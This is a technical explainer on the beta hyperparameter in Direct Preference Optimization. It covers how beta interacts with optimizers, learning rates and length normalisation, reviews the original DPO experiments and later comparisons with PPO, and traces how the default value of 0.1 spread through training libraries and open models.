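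Kruzhilov shows that the multiplier appears for any loss of the form −log F(beta × margin), where F turns a margin into a preference probability. This includes the version that replaces DPO's logistic noise with Gaussian noise. In IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, the initial gradient is instead proportional to 1 / beta, so a smaller beta gives larger first steps.

### Where training stops

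A real run has a limited number of steps, a learning rate that usually decays, and noise from sampling small batches. Kruzhilov represents all of these with one number, a tolerance τ. Once a pair's gradient weight falls below τ, further updates to its margin are negligible. Writing Δ for the log-ratio margin, the stopping condition is:

β · σ(−βΔ) = τ

Since σ(−βΔ) equals 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), this rearranges to exp(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and the margin at which training stops is:

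Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), for β > 2τ

The formula applies to a single pair whose label never changes. The pair's gradient weight is largest at the start of training, when it equals β/2. If β/2 is no greater than τ, that weight is negligible from the first step and the policy stays where it began. Kruzhilov calls this range, β ≤ 2τ, the dead zone.

Just above the dead zone, a higher beta lets training continue for longer, and the stopping margin rises steeply. To find where it peaks, set the derivative with respect to β to zero and write v for β/τ − 1. The condition becomes:

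log v = 1 + 1/v

Its only solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the stopping margin peaks at about 0.28/τ when β ≈ 4.6τ. At higher β, the logarithm grows slowly while 1/β keeps shrinking, so the margin declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

For example, when τ is 0.0006, the dead zone extends to a beta of 0.0012, and the stopping margin peaks at about 460 nats when beta is near 0.0028. The margin falls to about 275 nats when beta is 0.01 and 51 nats when it is 0.1.

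The beta at which the dead zone ends and the beta at which movement peaks both depend on the training set-up. In Kruzhilov's model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves both betas. A peak measured in one experiment is therefore not a recommended setting for another.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with 14 values of beta, all at a learning rate of 0.0002. The KL divergence below is a per-token average, estimated from responses the trained policy generated for validation prompts. Each row describes the checkpoint that best separated the validation pairs.

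| Beta | KL per token (nats) | Mean log-ratio margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

Movement away from the reference model peaks at a beta of about 0.0025 to 0.003 and falls on both sides. In practice, then, a smaller beta does not always lead to more movement. The run at 0.0005, the smallest beta tested, moved less than the run at 0.075.

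The shape of the curve fits the formula, though the fit is less impressive than it may look. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the position of the peak and from the shape of the whole curve, and got 0.00060 and 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same sweep, as the paper acknowledges, so their agreement is not an independent test. The formula also gives margins several times larger than the measured averages, and Kruzhilov fits the height of the curve separately. The model also still moves inside the dead zone. A beta of 0.001 lies in that zone, yet the run reached a per-token KL of 0.35, more than the run at 0.02. Kruzhilov attributes movement inside the zone to random variation in the updates, which the formula leaves out.

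The sweep also supports the conventional view over most of the range that people use. Every increase in beta from 0.003 to 0.3 reduced the KL divergence, and the unexpected behaviour occurs at values at least 30 times smaller than 0.1. However, the effect of beta was weaker than expected from the target margins. Raising beta tenfold, from 0.0075 to 0.075, reduced the mean margin about fourfold, from 91 to 22 nats.

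At the peak, the policy was also very far from the reference model. A per-token KL of 1 nat adds up to 200 nats over a 200-token response.

### Why most practitioners do not see the multiplier

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, rather than plain SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first average by the square root of the second plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If beta multiplies every gradient by 0.1, the numerator and denominator both shrink by the same factor, and the effect cancels. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used for the original DPO experiments, also divides by a running measure of gradient size.

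The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that the constant matters. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that AdamW's first updates shrink by half at a beta of about 0.00000065. A beta of 0.1 is roughly 150,000 times higher. The threshold drops as gradients grow during training.

The AdamW results match this estimate. Runs with beta at one millionth or below stayed close to the reference model, and their loss stayed near its starting value of 0.69. A run at 0.001 trained normally, although that value falls in the dead zone of the SGD sweep. Kruzhilov concludes that the coupling between beta and step size goes unnoticed at ordinary settings, from 0.01 to 0.2, because AdamW compensates for it.

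AdamW removes beta's effect as a multiplier on the gradient but not its effect inside the logistic function. A smaller beta still lets more pairs keep their influence for longer as their margins grow. The conventional expectation that a smaller beta moves the policy further from the reference model is therefore more reliable with an adaptive optimizer than with SGD.

Kruzhilov's experiments all used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, on models with at most about 4 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the SGD curve has the same shape for larger models or when training updates every weight.

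### Equal losses and different policies

The loss on a pair depends only on the product of beta and the log-ratio margin. A margin of 100 nats with beta at 0.01 gives a loss of 0.313, and so does a margin of 50 nats with beta at 0.02. Two runs can therefore have the same loss curve even though one policy has moved much further than the other.

Kruzhilov produced such a case by training Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with SGD. One run had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. The other had twice the beta and half the learning rate, so the product of the two settings was the same. After six epochs, averaged over four random seeds, the results were:

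| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token (nats) | 0.81 | 0.28 |

From the end of the first epoch, the validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, while the KL divergences differed by a factor of 3 to 4. The final policy with the lower KL divergence had a length-adjusted win rate about 14 percentage points higher than the other.

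At the start, both runs widen the log-ratio margin at about the same speed because the product of beta and learning rate is the same. The reward margin grows faster in the run with the higher beta, so that run's loss falls first. Its larger reward margins also make its pairs lose influence sooner, and the other run catches up. Both end with similar reward margins, but the run with the lower beta needs about twice the log-ratio margin to reach them.

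The losses do not always match. On HH-RLHF, a noisier conversation dataset, a similar pair of runs had validation losses up to 0.03 apart, and the policies still differed in KL divergence by a factor of about 2 to 3. Kruzhilov changed the learning rate along with beta, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of beta. They do show that comparing DPO losses, on training or validation data, is not a valid way to choose beta.

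The log-ratio margin and the KL divergence both avoid the problem. Dividing the logged reward margin by beta gives the log-ratio margin, while measuring the KL divergence requires sampling responses from the policy. Kruzhilov also evaluates every run with beta fixed at 1, regardless of the beta used in training.

### Changing beta and the learning rate together

Under SGD, a small beta slows training, but a higher learning rate can make up for much of the lost speed. Under an adaptive optimizer, a higher learning rate scales up the updates at every value of beta. With either kind of optimizer, an experiment that compares values of beta at one learning rate may give different results at another.

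*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search over learning rate and beta for paraphrase detection, where the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one the wrong label. The search first tried several learning rates with beta at 0.2, then several values of beta at the best learning rate. A beta of 0.2 came out slightly ahead, but this order favours 0.2 because the learning rate had already been tuned for it. The paper explains the result by saying that a smaller beta weakens the preference signal and a larger one can make updates too aggressive. That explanation fits training with SGD, but an adaptive optimizer would cancel most of the effect.

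*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) used a learning rate of 0.000005 for runs with a beta of 0.1 or 0.01, and one tenth of that for runs with a beta of 0.001, so the comparison between 0.1 and 0.01 is cleaner than any comparison involving 0.001. Under SGD, the lower learning rate would have added to the slowdown from the smaller beta. Under an adaptive optimizer, it would have been a sensible precaution, since a beta of 0.001 does little to restrain the policy.

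### A loss that separates the two roles

Kruzhilov proposes removing the multiplier from the loss itself. The new loss subtracts the starting value, log 2, from the DPO loss and divides the result by beta:

L_new = (1/β) · log[(1 + exp(−βΔ)) / 2]

This function is called the centered softplus. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which policy minimises the loss, so the optimum is the same as for DPO. The gradient weight becomes σ(−βΔ), without the beta in front. For the worked pair, the weight now falls steadily as beta rises, with values of 0.48, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.03 at the four settings.

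The same stopping condition now gives a margin of (1/β) · log[(1 − τ)/τ], where τ is a tolerance on the new weight. This margin is proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone or peak. The loss also shows how far a policy has moved. In a three-epoch version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training losses were −17.5 with beta at 0.01 and −9.0 with beta at 0.02, whereas the standard losses had been nearly identical.

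As beta approaches zero, the new loss becomes −Δ/2. Its slope is then the same for every pair, however large the margin gets, so the loss has no minimum. Kruzhilov found training at this limit less stable than at any positive beta.

The rewrite does not improve the trained model by itself. Under SGD, it matches standard DPO exactly in theory if the new learning rate is beta times the old one. Kruzhilov tested this with eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 and found no statistically significant difference on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval, a test of instruction following. The rewrite changes even less in practice with AdamW, because a constant factor in the loss affects that optimizer's updates only through gradient clipping and its small stabilising constant. The main benefit is therefore a more informative loss curve.

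### Summed and averaged log-ratios

A beta of 0.1 makes sense only for log-probabilities summed over a whole response, where small changes per token add up. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the reference model does, the response's log-ratio is almost 10 nats. Multiplying by 0.1 gives a reward of about 1, where the logistic function is still clearly sensitive to changes.

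Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before multiplying by beta. With |y| for the number of tokens in response y, its implicit reward is:

r̂_norm(x, y) = (β / |y|) · [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose the chosen response in the worked pair has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 125. The log-ratios of +2 and −5 become per-token averages of +0.02 and −0.04, and the margin shrinks from 7 to 0.06. With beta at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.006 and the loss is 0.690, barely below its starting value. With beta at 5, the reward margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. A beta of 5 would be as unsuitable for the summed log-ratios as 0.1 is for the averages, because the reward margin would be 35 and the pair would have almost no gradient.

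For two responses of equal length, dividing the normalised beta by the number of tokens gives the equivalent beta for standard DPO:

| Tokens in each response | Standard beta equivalent to a normalised beta of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 |

A length-normalised beta of 5 is looser than a standard beta of 0.1 for any response longer than 50 tokens. For 200-token responses, a 75% preference probability requires a log-ratio margin of 44 nats, compared with 11 nats for standard DPO at 0.1.

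No single conversion exists when the lengths differ. In the 100-token and 125-token example, the loss multiplies the chosen log-ratio by 0.05 and the rejected one by 0.04, whereas the original derivation uses the same beta for every response to a prompt. A policy trained with the normalised loss is generally not the best policy for its own implicit reward under the RLHF objective.

Normalising by length is meant to reduce the influence of response length on the standard loss, where tiny changes in token probabilities can add up to a large log-ratio over a long response. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a length-normalised version, LN-DPO, and reported that it was more stable across hyperparameters than standard DPO and produced shorter responses.

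The best-known recipe with a large beta is the one for Tülu 3, a family of open post-trained models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports a beta of 5 with the length-normalised loss for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, and learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ respectively. *Olmo 3*, a later open recipe, divides beta by response length in the loss and also lists a beta of 5 for its 7B and 32B reasoning models and its 7B instruction-following model. Its developers kept beta fixed and varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, settling on learning rates from 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

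Tülu 3's preliminary tests show how strongly beta interacts with the amount of training. The developers trained an early 8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged its benchmark scores. The starting model scored 55.7. With the normalised loss, the results were:

| Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
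| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

At the higher learning rate and three epochs, a larger beta limited the damage, but keeping beta at 5 and cutting either the learning rate or the number of epochs worked better than raising beta. The developers concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model. However, they report just one run of standard DPO, which scored 55.2 with beta at 0.1 and three epochs. With beta at 5 and the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, the normalised loss scored 53.4. It outperformed standard DPO only when trained with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs, and the developers report no standard DPO run with either change.

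Summing log-probabilities over tokens and dividing that sum by length are both still in use. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes standard DPO experiments that use the sum and an OLMo 2 experiment that divides by length and sets beta to 5. Copying a value of beta from one recipe to another therefore requires checking which loss each one uses.

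## The original experiments and the beta values they used

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising forum posts, and replying to a single message from a user. The loss used summed log-ratios in all three, so the beta values are on the same scale as the 0.1 that standard DPO uses today.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Beta |
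|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2-large | 774 million | 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 |
| Summarisation | GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.5 |
| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 0.1 |

The default configuration used a beta of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and the RMSprop optimizer. The learning rate rose linearly from zero to 1 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 150 steps. The summarisation experiments used a beta of 0.5, with all other settings unchanged.

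### Sentiment, where the true reward was known

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb. They then gave it 25,000 review openings, each two to eight tokens long, and sampled four continuations for each. A separate classifier, which estimates how positive a text is, scored the continuations, and its score served as the true reward. The four continuations of each opening make six pairs, or 150,000 pairs in all. In each pair, the continuation with the higher score became the chosen response.

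The researchers then compared DPO with several other methods in 22 training runs. Some PPO runs used a reward model fitted to the pairs, and others used the classifier's scores, which were the true reward. To vary how far the policy could move, the researchers ran DPO at four values of beta and PPO at target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model, and plotted one against the other. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with the PPO runs that trained on the true reward.

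In principle, no policy can earn more reward than an exact solution to the RLHF objective at the same KL divergence, because that policy would score higher on the objective and the solution would not be exact. DPO's lead over PPO with the true reward therefore means that PPO had not optimised its objective well. Rafailov and colleagues had tried to improve PPO's results by running a modified implementation alongside an off-the-shelf one, with normalised rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 samples in the modified version.

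The experiment is much less informative about beta. The four values span a hundredfold range, but the plot groups its points by method, so it does not show which beta did best.

In addition, the continuation with the higher score was always labeled as preferred, so no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss. Beta therefore does not determine a single optimal policy. Each run moves through a range of KL divergences, and two runs with different betas can reach the same divergence at different steps.

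### Summarisation and the human study

The summarisation task used Reddit posts and the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their 2020 paper. DPO and PPO both started from the same GPT-J model, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The summaries in the preference pairs came from a different model, fine-tuned in a similar way. GPT-4 compared each new summary with one written by a person.

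At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, where sampling is more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses from the starting model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

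Unlikelihood training, the simpler method that lacks DPO's weighting of pairs, was usable for sentiment but failed at summarization. Its summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

Because a 4-point gap depends on the judge, Rafailov and colleagues also recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background. The volunteers compared DPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.25 with PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0, and preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 64%. The true interval is somewhat wider because two people judged most of the pairs.

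When asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked for concision, the figure rose to 54%. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, and because GPT-4 under the first prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but whether DPO beat PPO in GPT-4's comparisons depended on whether the prompt asked for concision.

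The volunteers also compared PPO with the SFT model and preferred the SFT model 43% of the time. PPO had apparently not improved much on its starting point, so it was not a very demanding baseline.

To see whether the policies would transfer, the researchers tested them on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. Both usually lost to the summaries supplied with the dataset, but DPO won more often than PPO. Their win rates were 0.36 and 0.26 at a temperature of 0, and 0.31 and 0.23 at a temperature of 0.25. DPO did better even though PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without preference labels.

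### Dialogue, without a working PPO model

The dialogue data came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), which contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected response. No SFT model was available for this dataset, so the experiment used Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on the chosen responses.

The DPO researchers had no good PPO model to compare with. They tried a publicly available one trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia-2.8B. Instead, they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO, since both optimise the same learned reward. DPO matched or beat this proxy, which takes a lot of compute because it generates 128 responses to every query. Among the computationally efficient methods, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own chosen responses.

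Some of those chosen responses were poor. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asks for 7 plus 2 and the dataset's preferred answer is 11. The DPO model got the sum right but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picked the dataset's answer and wrongly described it as accurate.

### What the experiments can support about beta

Only the sentiment task used more than one value of beta. Summarisation used one value, 0.5, and dialogue used another, so we can't tell from either whether a different beta would have done better. Rafailov and colleagues say they did not meaningfully tune beta for summarisation and that the results may therefore underestimate DPO. They give no reason for choosing 0.5.

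Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the target log-ratio margin to a fifth. The paper's largest model was therefore trained under a much tighter constraint than the default, on the only task where DPO was compared with a working PPO model and evaluated by human judges. The evidence for 0.1 comes from the dialogue result and part of the sentiment result, though the paper doesn't report how much of the latter used 0.1.

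The paper does support the more modest conclusion that DPO can work without a careful search for beta. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO removes the need for significant hyperparameter tuning. They got good results with two untuned values of beta, one five times the other, although on different tasks and with different models. They did not test beta on a model with more than 6 billion parameters, and their dialogues were limited to one exchange.

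### Later comparisons with better-tuned PPO

If weak PPO runs explain part of DPO's lead, better PPO runs should reduce or reverse it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They ran DPO with the original paper's beta of 0.1 and learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and reported the best result from several batch sizes, but they put more work into PPO.

Three changes produced most of the improvement: normalising the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected; increasing the batch size from 64 to 512; and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The table shows their cumulative effect on the share of APPS programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved with at least one of five generated programs.

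| Method | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% |

PPO either halved the SFT model's score on introductory problems or produced the best result in the table, depending on these details. Iterative DPO, which trains on pairs sampled from the model itself and labelled by running test cases, did slightly worse than SFT. On CodeContests, a harder set, ordinary DPO scored 0% and produced many meaningless code snippets, while PPO reached 22.4%.

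Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, which supplied the PPO comparison that the original dialogue experiment lacked. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's better on 30, with 28 ties. The sample is small, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. But human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%, and a reward model that neither method had trained on gave average scores of 0.532 to SFT, 0.611 to DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Beta does not seem to explain the gap, since DPO's score varied by only 0.014 between betas of 0.05 and 0.2.

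The choice of reference model mattered far more. On a safety dataset, DPO starting from a general instruction-following model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. First fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses raised the rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the general instruction-following model. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness to responses that the preference data do not cover, the problem that the earlier three-response example illustrated. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses raised the rate to 99.9%, but the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

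This study is still a standard reference for comparing DPO directly with RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a review from October 2026, reports the same figures of 42, 28 and 30 as evidence that DPO can do worse than RLHF.

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on fresh responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these differences in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, once on pairs generated by the starting model and once on pairs regenerated during training. They also trained it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value network because it samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with a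 GPT-4 judge. The two columns come from separate training runs, one on mathematics and one on general instructions.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh responses, DPO did as well as GRPO on mathematics and better on AlpacaEval 2, so most of offline DPO's deficit in this experiment came from stale data, not from its loss. The offline pairs were also the model's own responses, and were stale only because the policy had changed since generating them. Updating the sampling model every ten steps gave nearly all of the benefit of fresh responses. This finding may not generalise, since iterative DPO did not help in Xu and colleagues' code experiments, although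 it refreshed its data much less often there.

A large benchmark from Google fits this account. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen methods in more than 3,500 runs on Reddit summarisation and HH-RLHF. DPO finished among the best and PPO did not, but this version of DPO collected new preferences during training. The result is also weak evidence against well-tuned PPO, because each method had a fixed budget that covered three values of each of three hyperparameters, the model had 2 billion parameters, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time.

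*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), the most recent controlled comparison, used ordinary offline DPO with beta at 0.1. It tested variants of GRPO but not PPO. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the same data pipeline and learning rate for each method. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best GRPO variant solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead of the same variant, at 34.0% against 32.5%. DPO still trailed SFT at 3 billion, at 14.4% against 18.4%, and overtook it only at 7 billion, at 83.9% against 76.4%. Li reports no reinforcement learning results for these two larger models.

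Reinforcement learning also lost its advantage outside the training task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 percentage points of one another, and the GRPO variant dropped from first to fourth. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm mainly affected how well the models followed the expected answer format.

The quality of the preference data may matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites experiments in which better data improved results by 8% and replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%. It puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of the simpler methods.

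## How 0.1 became the usual setting

Most DPO software now offers 0.1 as a default or example value of beta. The number spread through shared code and a few successful open models, although neither the original experiments nor the later comparisons with PPO showed that it was the best value.

### KL coefficients before DPO

DPO's beta is formally the KL coefficient of RLHF, so earlier RLHF projects are one place to look for a value. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a fixed coefficient of 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. For continuing a story in a given style, they set a target for the KL divergence instead, because runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A controller raised the coefficient when the divergence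 was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description.

The fixed coefficients used by Ziegler and colleagues are on a different scale from DPO's beta. They normalised the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whereas DPO measures rewards in log-odds of preference. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 2, normalising would halve every reward gap, so a coefficient of 0.1 on the normalised rewards would have the same optimal policy as 0.2 on the raw ones. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the equivalent would be 0.05. Converting the paper's 0.1 into a DPO beta therefore requires knowing that standard deviation.

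Stiennon and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 in their 2020 summarisation work. They shifted the rewards so that human-written summaries averaged 0, which leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. If their reward model's scores were accurate log-odds, their 0.05 is equivalent to a DPO beta of 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues later trained a model of similar size on the same human preferences with a beta of 0.5, ten times as high. This is the closest comparison between the two literatures, and it suggests that the DPO researchers did not simply carry over the earlier coefficient.

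For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested a range of KL coefficients and found that human ratings were highest at about 0.01 to 0.02. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results. But they also mixed pretraining data into the PPO stage, which further restrains the policy and has no equivalent in DPO.

The best coefficient also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that lowering the coefficient greatly reduced overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was more robust and reached higher performance at a smaller coefficient, probably because larger reward models are harder to exploit. Even a correctly rescaled PPO coefficient may therefore not suit DPO, which has no separate reward model. The earlier work gives at most a rough order of magnitude, and its values are mostly below 0.1.

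### From one library to the next

The original DPO paper's default of 0.1 soon appeared in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. An early version of the library's *DPO Trainer* documentation sets beta to 0.1 in its example and describes the parameter as "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5". *DPOLoss*, in PyTorch's torchtune library, has the same default, gives the same range and cites TRL's implementation as its basis. A source file from Cerebras, an AI chip maker, also gives this range and credits TRL.

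The comment probably originated in the code that Rafailov and colleagues released with their paper. The endpoints of its range match the values they used for dialogue and summarisation, and they had not meaningfully tuned the higher one. If that is the origin, the "typical" range is only what one research group used in 2023. None of the libraries that repeat the range cites an experiment comparing values inside it with values outside it.

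The range in the comment may also have influenced which other settings people tried, because 0.1 is its lower end. A developer who followed the comment would try 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5, which all constrain the policy more tightly, and would have no reason to try 0.05 or 0.01, even though much of the later evidence supports those lower values.

The comment, which PyTorch also keeps in torchtune's source code, also includes the remark that "we ignore the reference model" as beta approaches 0. This describes the RLHF objective well, since the KL penalty disappears and only the reward matters, but it is less helpful for understanding the DPO loss. When beta is exactly 0, the gradient of the DPO loss is zero and the policy stays identical to the reference model.

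### Zephyr and Tülu 2

In his lecture, Lambert says that people did not find data and settings that worked for DPO until about autumn 2023, and that two families of open models, Zephyr and Tülu 2, then led many others to adopt it. Both used a beta of 0.1.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4-rated responses for each of about 64,000 prompts. They used the response with the highest average rating as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They trained for three epochs with a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 32. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, which has ten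 times as many parameters.

These results made DPO attractive to groups that could not run PPO, but they are not evidence that 0.1 was a good choice. Tunstall and colleagues compared different numbers of epochs but reported only one value of beta. They explain that beta controls deviation from the reference model but give no reason for setting it to 0.1.

A month later, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied Zephyr's DPO settings to Llama 2 models of three sizes and wrote that the settings "surprisingly" scaled. The table shows the win rate on the original AlpacaEval and the average over seven benchmarks that include it. In the original AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model.

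| Parameters | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO | Average before DPO | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9% | 85.1% | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 78.9% | 89.5% | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 86.6% | 95.1% | 73.8 | 72.1 |

Training was stable at every model size, and the win rate rose by 8 to 11 points. The average score barely changed at 13 billion parameters and fell at 70 billion, mainly because accuracy on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, dropped from 53.6% to 35.8%. Ivison and colleagues attribute the multilingual losses to training data that was mostly English. A higher beta might have limited these losses, but the paper reports no run with a different value.

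The 70-billion-parameter model mattered because many people doubted that DPO would work at that scale. *RLHF progress*, a post on Interconnects that announced Tülu 2, says that everyone had been asking when DPO would appear in a notable large-scale model. Ivison and colleagues kept beta at 0.1 and single out the learning rate instead. They describe 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate in the original paper, as necessary for stable and effective training.

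### The released Zephyr recipe uses 0.01

The Zephyr paper refers readers to a public repository, the Alignment Handbook, for its full set of hyperparameters. The recipe there differs from the paper in setting beta to 0.01 and training for one epoch instead of three.

Zephyr's developers changed its training recipe after publication. They had found problems, including a bug in the learning-rate schedule that ended supervised fine-tuning early. After accounting for these problems, they found that one epoch with beta at 0.01 was enough to match the original model, which had trained for three epochs at 0.1. This shows that Zephyr's performance did not depend on a beta of 0.1, but it doesn't isolate the effect of beta, because the number of epochs and the starting model also changed.

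Two people can both claim to use the Zephyr setting while their values of beta differ by a factor of ten. In *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user eengad asked whether the developer of a small Gemma model had used 0.1, which eengad believed was the handbook's default. The developer had used 0.01, taken from what the reply called the "original recipe", and thought that a newer recipe used 0.05. Tülu 2 had copied the settings in the Zephyr paper, and its success helped to spread 0.1 rather than the revised value of 0.01.

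### Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3 is the most prominent example of a model trained using DPO with a beta of 0.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta set the learning rate to 10⁻⁵.

That learning rate is 20 times Zephyr's and 10 times the original paper's, so the shared beta does not mean that the three projects held their policies equally close to the reference model. Meta also changed the loss. It excluded formatting tokens, such as those that end a response, because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected response and the loss would push their probabilities in both directions at once. It also added an ordinary imitation term on the chosen response:

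L = L_DPO (with beta at 0.1) + 0.2 · L_NLL

L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, the same kind of loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. Its coefficient of 0.2 controls how strongly training directly raises the chosen response's probability, and has no effect on the scale of the implicit reward.

### Where 0.2 comes from

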